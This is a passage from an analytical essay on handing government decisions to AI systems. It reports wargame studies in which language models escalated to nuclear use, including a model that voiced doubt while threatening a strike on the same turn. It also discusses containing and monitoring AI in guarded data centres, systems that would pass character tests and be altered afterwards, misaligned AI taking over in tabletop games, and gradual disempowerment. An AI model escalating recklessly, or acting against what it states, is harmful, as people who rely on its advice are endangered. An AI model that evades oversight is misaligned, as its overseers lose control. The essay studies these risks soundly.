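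Depending on the model, 8–23% of the answers about escalation were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people, so it is hard to tell whether these rates are too high. They cite an earlier wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

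The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency is not a sign of restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

Some changes in the answers may be reasonable. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, and the two countries have different nuclear policies. A change that comes only from the language of the conversation is harder to defend. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional dispute and made a single decision after the same history. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. These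 systems fail the coherence condition, and it's unclear which of their answers a government would be trusting if it delegated to them.

The figures look much worse when models play out a whole crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one.

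Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, including a minimal one, even when it was losing.

The two studies' results differ partly because a game offers many chances to escalate. The average game lasted about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. The much higher rates that Payne found must have other causes. The models were different, and each had an opponent that was also escalating. They were also playing a game with a winner and no real victims, which may have encouraged them to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

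Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the result is a warning for any government that wants AI to decide because time is short, since a system that looks restrained in tests without a deadline might behave very differently when it has a few days left.

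All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and newer ones may behave better. But more capable models would not necessarily be more restrained, since Claude, the best player overall, succeeded largely by escalating.

### A superintelligence that doubts itself

One of the main fears about autonomous AI is that a very capable system could act confidently on a mistake before anyone else noticed it. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but he doesn't think this is almost certain. One reason is that developers might be able to make a superintelligence humble, cautious and multilateral.

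A humble system would take seriously the chance that someone who disagreed with it was right. Schwitzgebel compares such a system to a professor teaching Kant, who could out-argue any undergraduate but can still accept that a student may be right about how to read a passage. It may help the professor to imagine an equally expert philosopher who shares the student's view. A superintelligence could similarly imagine another superintelligence that disagreed with it.

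A cautious system would often hold back from doing what it thought best if that would be disruptive. It would take a small step, wait to see the result, and reassess. Schwitzgebel objects to moral theories that tell everyone to bring about whatever outcome they calculate to be best. If an action takes only one agent, a single dissenter can carry it out even when 99% of people think it is a mistake. A multilateral system would avoid this by seeking support from others before it acted, including people and AI systems with different designs or goals. It would present both sides of an argument fairly and not manipulate anyone into agreeing.

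Schwitzgebel finds a precedent in Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that sudden change has wide and unforeseeable consequences. This would be true even for superintelligences if there were more than one. To predict a rival's actions, each might have to reproduce all of the rival's reasoning while the rival tried to do the same to it, so neither could reliably foresee the result.

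Schwitzgebel also draws on ancient Daoism. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people as a nature lover regards wild animals, valuing their lives as they are and letting nature take its sometimes painful course. Bentham's Bulldog wants the reverse, and treats people's neglect of suffering wild animals as a likely moral error that AI should correct. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post worried that the Daoist attitude could lead an AI to preserve people like scenery or steer them invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. It seems safer for a humble AI to take people seriously as partners in an argument.

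A system can admit doubt and still act as though it had none. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and it threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Developers would therefore have to test whether a system's doubts change its actions, which is harder than training it to express them.

Restraint can also be a disadvantage when rivals don't share it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and did what it had announced. The other models learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four games. A humble superintelligence might lose to a reckless one in the same way, and Greenblatt worries about this competitive pressure. Governments could reduce it by requiring the same restraint from every powerful system. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar safeguard against power grabs.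 Governments would hand over power only if the leading companies' AI systems all agreed on the plan, and human and AI investigators would check that the systems had not colluded.

A humble system would also lose much of the speed that makes autonomous AI attractive. It would probably respond to the successor application by allowing one generation, waiting to see what happened and asking for support before allowing the next. It could still move faster than people could follow if it asked only other AI systems, but it would return to being an adviser if it waited for the ministers each time.

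## Whether a handoff could be legitimate and reversible

Suppose the government gives the successor application to an AI system that has passed every test anyone could devise, and the system decides well. A citizen could still object that nobody asked her. If the system later started to decide badly, people might no longer be able to take back control of the decisions.

### Knowing better and being in charge

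The philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know much better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. His reply to the expert who wants power is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon may be certain that a patient needs an operation, but she can't operate if he refuses.

Estlund thinks political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by the well educated fails this test because a reasonable person can suspect, without having to prove it, that educated people share biases their education didn't remove. A reasonable person could suspect similar biases in an AI system trained on text and rewards chosen by one company.

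Results still matter to Estlund. If only fairness mattered, ministers could toss a coin, which treats everyone's opinion equally by giving it no weight. He defends democracy partly because it should do better than chance. The same reasoning could support letting AI decide routine permits, since a reasonable person might have no grounds left for suspicion after a long record of good decisions, but successor applications offer no such record.

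Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano), starts from equality in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about justice and tend to confuse what suits people like themselves with what is good for everybody, yet the law binds them all. He argues that people can all see for themselves that they are treated as equals only if each has an equal say. An AI system might weigh everyone's interests equally, but citizens would have to trust that it did.

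Thomas Christiano also denies that a majority has the authority to take away a minority's vote, since the majority's authority comes from the equality of all voters. It seems natural to extend this to a majority that wants to give up everyone's vote permanently. The people who opposed the plan, and everyone born later, would live under a ruler they had never accepted.

The opposite view is that only the quality of the decisions matters. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended it, and Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible. One argument for it is that few people think we wrong children by denying them the vote. Similarly, nobody asks people who know nothing about cancer which treatments researchers should develop, yet most voters know little about what they are voting on. Neither example quite fits a handoff, because children get the vote when they grow up and patients can refuse a treatment,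 but nobody can opt out of a successor system that has escaped control.

That last point counts against the ministers too, because their approval could kill people in countries that never elected them. An AI system might give foreigners' interests more weight than the ministers would, but foreigners still wouldn't have a say in the decision.

### Representatives, digital minds and distant stars

Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise people. One is that voters already hand most decisions to elected representatives, so handing them to wise AI systems could be a further step in the same direction. This comparison works only if the handoff is reversible, because a ruler that nobody can remove is not a representative. Voters can dismiss a representative at the next election, and a parliament can change the law if it dislikes what its central bank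 does. An AI system with a five-year term and a real chance of losing office would be fairly similar.

Another reply is that keeping humans in power might disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future beings with feelings to be digital, and fears that people would ignore their interests on an enormous scale. Giving digital minds political rights would fit the liberal tradition. They would soon outnumber people, so most decisions would pass to them without anyone abolishing democracy. Bentham's Bulldog cites Bostrom's rough estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and concludes that a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for each person who lost influence.

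The conclusion depends almost entirely on the estimated number of digital minds. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a handoff would protect them would give an expected benefit of a billion minds per human. Anyone planning a coup could use the same arithmetic by promising to look after digital minds. Some readers of Bentham's Bulldog also doubted the estimate, because developers might prefer to build a few very large minds.

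A more practical objection from readers was that states and companies can rewrite or copy an AI system, which they can't do to a person. Suppose digital minds can vote, a country has 50 million human voters, and running one digital mind costs $1,000 a year. A company could then outvote the humans for about $50 billion a year. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AI systems under a company's influence would not be the wise and virtuous kind the essay is about. The objector replied that a company could build virtuous systems to win the handoff and alter them afterwards. Someone trying to take over an ordinary state has to win over the courts, the army and the civil service separately. If AI systems ran all of these, whoever could rewrite the systems might take control of every institution at once. This seems right, and testing the systems' character before the handoff would not help, because they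 would be virtuous when tested and altered only later.

Another reader saw a contradiction in the plan. If human values differ from the true morality, a system aligned with people should follow those values. A system that follows the true morality instead would have a reason to take control without people's consent.

A more sympathetic reader separated control over one's own life from control over society. Most people already have almost no influence on national decisions, and they might live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do today. This makes a handoff less frightening, but it doesn't answer Estlund's question, which also applies to the emperor.

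Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. Few people have strong preferences about distant galaxies, so humans would give up little they care about. The bargain could settle much of the philosophical dispute. However, the successor application concerns people on Earth in the next few years, so the bargain would leave that decision with humans.

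### Whether the public would accept it

Some psychological evidence suggests that many people care about who decides, not only about the outcome. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine studies on medical, legal, military and driving decisions. People disliked having a machine make the choice even when the outcome was good. They objected mainly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice made it more acceptable.

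People answer differently when the alternative to an algorithm is a politician. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, but opinion varied by country, with 66% in favour in Spain and 69% against in Britain. In China, 75% were in favour, while in the United States 60% were against.

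Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the exact level of support now. The 2021 answers may also reflect how people felt about their politicians more than what they thought of AI. To get real consent, a government would have to ask people about a specific system with specific powers and tell them how they could take those powers back. Even then, a 51% majority would leave nearly half the population under an arrangement they had rejected.

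### Official limits

Governments have set their clearest limit on handing decisions to AI in the case of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use these weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

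Turning the statement into a rule has proved harder. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that no nuclear-weapon state supported it, so China must have abstained. The United States had complained that another resolution on military AI could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

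ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) varies between "any military decisions" and "major" operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

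The new understanding covers more decisions than the one in Lima, but it requires less human control. A general who presses a button on an AI system's instructions is "involved", though he may control very little.

The day after Bessent spoke, a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They met under a convention that has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a deal (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

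These limits mostly concern the final order, which may be the easiest part to keep in human hands. Governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. AI is already entering the earlier steps. In March the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called it "integral" to the command's interpretation of large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), and warns that the speed of AI could undermine human oversight of both war plans and the decisions themselves. A president could rely on an AI system's account of an attack, pick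 from a list of strikes the system had drawn up, and still comply with the Lima statement.

Pope Leo XIV set a higher standard on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists and others that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (English version quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). A minister who approves a recommendation without examining it would not meet that standard.

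The full address, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), applies this standard well beyond war. His examples include putting somebody on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, where the person may be reduced to data. He also rejects giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He says they are tools that experience neither joy nor pain, and that personhood would leave the people they harmed to confront a faceless entity. Bentham's Bulldog's argument from digital minds fails if he is right about their experience. His point about responsibility stands even if he is wrong about that, because a citizen needs somebody who can answer her complaint and put things right. Leo XIV wants institutions, especially international ones, that let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy.

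### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without voting to hand it over. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental progress in AI could be enough to erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed anyone. They argue that this loss of influence could eventually become an existential catastrophe.

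Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the officials might refuse an outrageous order. Companies need workers and customers. Votes and laws help keep these institutions responsive, but so does people's ability to withhold their work or money. As AI systems take over the work, people lose that leverage.

Suppose a state collects $800 billion a year from taxes on wages and $200 billion from companies. AI then replaces most workers. Wage taxes fall to $80 billion, but taxes on AI companies rise to $1.5 trillion. The state is now richer, and its citizens' work supplies about 5% of its revenue instead of 80%. If a policy benefits the AI companies and harms the citizens, the government has a strong financial reason to choose it. Some oil states already resemble this, because a government funded by oil has less need to keep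 its people productive or content.

The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and the laws they obtain can make it easier to replace more workers. AI systems that write the news and act as companions could also make the changes seem natural. Citizens might still vote, but for parties that depend on the same companies for money and advice.

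Making each AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent this. An obedient system will still help a company replace its staff, or help a tax office collect money from whoever has it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination, broad regulation, and more research on how to strengthen human influence.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a good handoff could look rather like this, with AI systems gradually making more of the important decisions, except that the systems would be morally scrupulous and would not simply maximise profits. That might protect people's welfare, but people would depend on the character of those systems and have little to bargain with if it changed.

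People could interrupt the loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes as a risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Workers who lose their jobs still have votes for a while and could use them to tax or restrict AI. Whether they would act in time is uncertain. The early stages might bring cheaper goods and better public services, so voters could be better off each year until they needed leverage they no longer had.

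### Handing decisions back

Handback is the return of decisions from AI systems to humans after a handoff. AI systems might choose it if they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake by human standards. Perhaps too few people had agreed to it, or the danger used to justify it was smaller than everyone had thought. They might also choose it after finishing a limited job, such as ending a race between rival developers, and leave the next stage to people.

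A more cautious system might hand the decision back if it couldn't be sure of staying trustworthy. That might happen if it could finish the job only by becoming much more capable, or by acting in circumstances very different from any it had met before. A system might even discover that it was misaligned and still be honest enough to say so and step down. This is hard to rely on, because a system with otherwise bad aims would need unusually good ones on this point.

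The easiest case to plan for would be the one in which the job is finished. A parliament could give an AI system authority over successor applications for two years, after which the power would return to ministers unless parliament voted to renew it. This would also partly satisfy Estlund and Thomas Christiano, because people could still refuse.

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that an early handoff should be reversible, and suggests that people could retake control through a legal process like a constitutional convention. The essay adds that current models' answers already show more concern about permanently fixing values than most people's do, though a model's self-reports are weak evidence. It argues that leaving humans in charge can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

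That is true, and approving the successor application could itself be such a mistake. But a government that keeps a decision this year can usually delegate it next year. After a full handoff, taking decisions back depends on the AI systems' cooperation. In Kokotajlo's terms, a decision handoff is securely reversible only if a trust handoff has not also happened. If AI systems could overpower anyone who tried to enforce the two-year limit, the limit would work only if they complied. So reversal is most credible for narrow powers, such as routine permits, where people keep control of the computers, the army and the courts.

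### Keeping the skill to take over

Even if AI systems were willing to hand decisions back, people would still have to be able to make them. An institution can keep its building, budget and legal powers when its staff no longer know how to do the work. If a tenth of a ministry's experts left each year and their replacements only supervised AI, then after ten years about 35% of the staff would have decided a case themselves, and after 20 years about 12%.

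People would probably stay busy during a handoff, but they could lose the ability to make hard decisions themselves. AI systems might consult them about their values, or about subjects the systems had not mastered, but commenting on a proposal is different from thinking of the options, choosing one under pressure and carrying it out. People learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it, and a ministry is likely to hand over its most demanding cases first. Officials could go on making competent-sounding comments for years after they had lost the ability to do the work. If the AI performed well, no failure would expose the loss, and paying people to practise would look like a waste of money.

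Polish doctors' detection rates fell within months after they got AI, which suggests that such a loss could be quick. Aviation had a disaster of this kind in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot couldn't handle the situation and disconnected without warning. The pilots had to fly by hand, misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had not practised manual flying at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

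Airline pilots go back to a simulator, typically every six to twelve months, to practise emergencies that most of them will never meet. Reactor crews train even more. In the United States they commonly spend about one week in every five or six on training, and take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. To keep an active licence, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, because simulator practice is not considered sufficient on its own. One who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to duty.

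A ministry could copy much of this. It might send a random 5% of permit applications to officials who decide them from start to finish without AI. If it received 10,000 applications a year and each official needed to decide about 100 to stay competent, that would be enough for five officials. They would also need exercises in which an adviser fails halfway through, and someone with the authority to take them off duty if they did badly. Their budget should not depend on how well the AI is doing, because cutting it is most tempting when the AI is doing well.

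The speed of AI systems makes a handoff harder to reverse. If they decide 300,000 cases a year and the remaining staff can manage 10,000, the staff could handle only one case in 30 after a handback. The ministry would need a list of which decisions to make first, which to postpone and which activities to shut down. It would also need files that a person could follow without help from the system that wrote them.

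Successor applications are also harder to simulate. A flight simulator works only if engineers know how the aircraft behaves, and nobody knows how a fifth generation of self-designed AI systems would behave, so an exercise could teach ministers to look for the wrong signs. Ministers could still practise the parts that don't depend on a correct forecast, such as demanding a new test, noticing that two advisers relied on the same file, or refusing when the deadline is close and everyone else wants to approve.

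## In what order the routes could be taken

A government can switch routes over time. Ministers who refuse the successor application this year could reconsider it in five years with better AI advisers, or in 25 years with enhanced researchers, and a later government could leave such decisions to AI altogether. So it makes sense to compare plans that take the routes in different orders. These plans differ mainly in how much time they need and who has to agree to allow that time.

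### Four plans

| Plan | Time it needs | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the most advanced AI, enhance humans, then build superintelligence | Several decades | Every country that could build such AI, for the whole period |
| Slow AI by treaty while advisers and alignment improve | About ten years | The United States and China, then other countries with big AI programmes or a part in making chips |
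| Build advisers quickly and use them to steer | Months to a few years | Only the people who build and use them |
| Hand decisions to AI early, because rivals will not wait | Weeks to months | One developer or one government |

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first plan, but they are much more confident in the halt than in enhancement. *Why would making humans smarter help?* calls it very uncertain whether enhancement would work out, and recommends investing in other projects alongside it. Somebody who wants to ban enhancement can still support the halt and argue about enhancement later. This makes the halt easier to join, but it might also make the halt harder to sustain for 30 years, since the countries would not have agreed on what they were waiting for. Dai prefers the same order. He doubts that, without a pause of several decades, people can deal with the dangers that would remain even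 if AI never seized power, such as the corruption of human values.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours come closest to the third plan. A developer can start building a fact-checker or a treaty auditor now, and the results would also help with the first two plans. But this plan alone does not stop the race between AI developers, and the hard decision may have to be made before the advisers are good enough to help.

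Hardly anyone recommends the fourth plan as a first choice. Greenblatt works on safer ways of deferring to AI in case nobody can get more time. But leaders might end up deferring to AI without planning to. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People play presidents, company heads and the AI systems. To beat their rivals, players usually let the AI systems improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they probably could not align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because the players were guessing and most games began from a situation like the one in *AI 2027*.

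### The treaty plan

The most detailed version of the second plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. *AI 2040* predicts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes and recommends Plan A, which would delay it to 2040. The table follows Kokotajlo's account and that of Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

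| Period | What the treaty limits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2030 | Companies stop training new models while inspectors locate the world's AI chips | The American president and China's leader |
| Early 2030s | AI can improve only up to a ceiling, which rises in steps | The two governments raise the ceiling together, and each country regulates its own companies |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | AI stays at the level of the best human experts, and economies can grow by about one doubling a year | Governments, with vast numbers of AI systems working on alignment and giving advice |
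| From about 2040 | The ceiling comes off once people are sure that AI is aligned | AI systems have the final say on matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and people keep control of ordinary policy |

The pause can continue past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved, and Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence if the trusted AI systems asked for it.

Until the handover, Plan A relies more on containing AI systems than on trusting them. They run in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Companies also have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders can check for dangerous methods or hidden biases. Kokotajlo expects leaders in the real world to trust AI too early and hand over decisions too late. Plan A is meant to get them to do both at about the same time, after the alignment work is finished.

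In practice, the decisions might pass to AI sooner. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2037, and everyone else lives on a dividend from the AI economy. Several years before the formal handover, people would have lost most of the leverage their work gives them and would be getting much of their understanding of politics from AI advisers.

The plan also depends on a narrow range of ability where AI is clever enough to solve alignment but too weak to escape. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubted that this range exists, arguing that a million digital von Neumanns would not stay inside anyone's political order. Another reader asked how the AI systems of 2040 had become good enough at philosophy to settle questions like what counts as torture. One of the authors replied that this might be very difficult and wished the group had thought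 about it more carefully.

Governments would settle disagreements about the ceiling by bargaining. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. One of the scenario's authors answered that even such a loose agreement would be much better than the present race, and invited critics to propose something better.

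The objection matters because the final sanction is severe. If the deal breaks down, both sides are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began. To make this credible, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The same critic points out that radar can show whether somebody has launched a nuclear missile, while the only sign of a breach of this treaty might be a disagreement among experts. A government could also trigger the destruction for an unrelated reason, if it thought its rival would suffer more.

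The authors give governments a 5–20% chance of adopting the plan or something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy while assuming the political change the policy needs. The authors answer, in Axios' *First look*, that it is still worth recommending a good policy to an audience that probably won't listen. Kokotajlo has since proposed a smaller first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese developers get much of their progress from American ones.

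### Why the plan leaves out enhancement

Plan A includes no human enhancement. Neither does Plan S, a full shutdown that *AI 2040* sketches as an alternative. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why, one of the authors replied that Plan S was only a sketch, and that enhancement was one of several things that could leave the world better prepared, along with better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors. Enhancement could also backfire. Gifted children might grow up and race to superintelligence even faster, or a million people might use early brain implants that drove them slightly insane. The author added that the subject upsets people and did not seem important enough to justify that.

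The reader answered that the extra time is for enhancement, just as somebody drunk or tired should wait before making an irreversible decision. The reader thought that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people might never have noticed the danger from AI. The author had not realised that the reader wanted to raise the intelligence of most of the population. That would take at least 40 years, because most parents would want to see the first enhanced children grow up before doing the same. The author also pointed out that many of the people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs.

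The 40-year estimate is less relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares, who need many enhanced researchers but not an enhanced population. Their researchers could start work after 20 to 25 years. Even this is too slow for Plan A, since a child conceived at the start of the treaty would be about nine in 2040. Adult methods might have fitted into the decade, but one of the people behind a proposal to edit genes in adult brains said in the discussion that the proposal had been much too optimistic.

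Governments could still combine the two plans by starting on enhancement immediately and extending the pause if alignment turned out to be too hard. The early investment would be fairly cheap insurance. The remark about the AI companies is fair, since intelligence does not guarantee caution, but many of the people trying to stop the race are also very clever.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose that building superintelligence now would end in catastrophe with probability p₀. Waiting T years lowers this to p₁, but each year of waiting carries a probability h of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. For waiting to succeed, the world has to get through all T years and then build safely. The chance of that is (1 − h)ᵀ × (1 − p₁), so waiting is better if

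1 − (1 − h)ᵀ × (1 − p₁) < p₀.

The figures in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The last two columns give the total chance of failure.

| Choice | Risk when people finally build | Total if h = 1% | Total if h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Wait 10 years and learn a lot | 20% | 28% | 35% |
| Wait 10 years and learn little | 30% | 37% | 43% |
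| Wait 30 years | 10% | 33% | 51% |

With these numbers, a 30-year wait is better than building now only if the yearly risk, h, is below about 1.3%. People who disagree about the plans mostly disagree about which values to put into the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built now would almost certainly kill everyone. If p₀ is 95%, the 30-year wait is better as long as h is below about 9%, so people who share their view need only a rough estimate of h.

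Alexander worries more about h. He lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and decaying politics among the dangers that grow while people wait for AI to help with them, and concludes that a delay should last decades at most. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement instead expected h to fall over time, since a century's delay would make the world safer if the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do today.

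The formula leaves out the danger that the treaty collapses. Friedman cites the authors' own estimate of a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If both count as a collapse, the risk is about 6% a year, and a 30-year halt would have only a 14% chance of lasting. Leaving other catastrophes aside, if a collapse merely returned everyone to the original 40% gamble, the attempt to wait would fail 36% of the time, which is still slightly better than building now. But if countries came out of the collapse with more chips and raced faster, so that the gamble became 50%, the attempt would fail 44% of the time, more than the 40% from building now.

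A lot therefore depends on the state of the world after a treaty breaks down. Plan A deals with this by destroying the new data centres. A reader proposed also dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and guessed that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again. One of the plan's authors thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful if nobody else had any.

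*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says people should prefer the full shutdown if they think the treaty would last and that more capable AI would either not help much with safety or be too dangerous. They should prefer Plan A if they think the treaty is fragile and that more capable AI would be both helpful and safe. About two of the group's games illustrate the danger of waiting without learning. In these games, governments restricted computing power so tightly that researchers made little progress on alignment for several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

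### MacAskill and Dai on what a pause buys

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued with Dai online about how quickly waiting reduces the risk. MacAskill favours a pause when AI reaches roughly human level, but he expects the first months of the pause to be the most valuable. If the value of a delay grows with the logarithm of its length, stretching a burst of AI progress from six months to a year is as valuable as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and much easier to arrange. He thinks the benefits level off even faster than that, partly because even a short delay keeps people from being taken by surprise.

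Dai replied that a good future may require people to solve several problems. In his example, the chance of solving a single problem is 50% today, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. For one problem, the first decade of waiting adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and the second adds only 12.5. But if people have to solve four such problems, the chance of solving them all rises from 6% to 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. He also expected each new generation of enhanced people to speed up the work. And humanity may have to reach some threshold of good sense before it can make a sound decision about AI, in which case the last years before the threshold would be worth the most.

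MacAskill's other suggestions resemble the third plan. He proposed building tools that would get AI working on these problems months earlier, and arranging for the most important decision-makers to listen to the results. Dai feared that this could backfire, since fooling human judges might be easier for AI than making progress in philosophy. He also asked what would happen if leaders could not or should not trust the results.

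Another participant then asked both of them what to do if there is no pause, and suggested one position MacAskill might hold, which was to leave the philosophical questions entirely to AI. The argument is that without a pause there will be no long, careful human debate, so either superintelligent AI or hurried people who have not reflected much will make the most important decisions. On this view, even today's Claude has better values and philosophical reasoning than the US president or the general public. The participant personally agreed with Dai that a pause with human enhancement would be best.

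Dai pointed out that AI can give different people very different answers, and wondered what Grok was telling Elon Musk about philosophy. If there were no pause, he would most want good strategic advice, because he has come to think that people are as bad at strategy as at philosophy. Someone with a billion dollars to spend could start by asking a trustworthy AI which questions to ask it.

Some decisions, such as how to respond to an attack already under way, probably do have to be made by either AI or hurried humans. That is less convincing as a reason for a handoff, because the same hurried humans would have to choose which AI to trust, with what values and for how long. If they are too rushed to judge the successor application, they are probably too rushed to make that choice. Unless a rival is about to act, they can also refuse the application for a year, which takes less wisdom than judging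 it or choosing an AI to trust.

### Speeding up the protective technologies

Much of this debate goes back to differential technology development, an idea Bostrom named in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The first plan applies this idea in an extreme form, by stopping AI while biology catches up. The third plan speeds up beneficial technologies without slowing down dangerous ones.

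The gap between the arrival of a protective tool and the arrival of the dangerous system it is meant to control is what matters. Suppose a tool for verifying a treaty would be ready 12 months after the dangerous system. Extra funding brings the tool forward by 24 months, but some of the research also helps AI developers and brings the dangerous system forward by 6 months. The tool now arrives 6 months before the system. If the research had brought the system forward by 15 months instead, the tool would still arrive 3 months after it, and people would have had 15 fewer months to prepare.

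It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that Bostrom's original paper recommended intelligence augmentation because it could make people smarter individually and collectively. The paper also recommended surveillance, and even getting superintelligence early, partly as a defence against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people would now call superintelligence a protective technology. Well-informed people also disagree about brain-computer interfaces. Some told Nielsen that these were obviously defensive because they would help people keep up with AI, while others thought they were obviously offensive. Nielsen notes that a company or government could use them to influence or dominate people.

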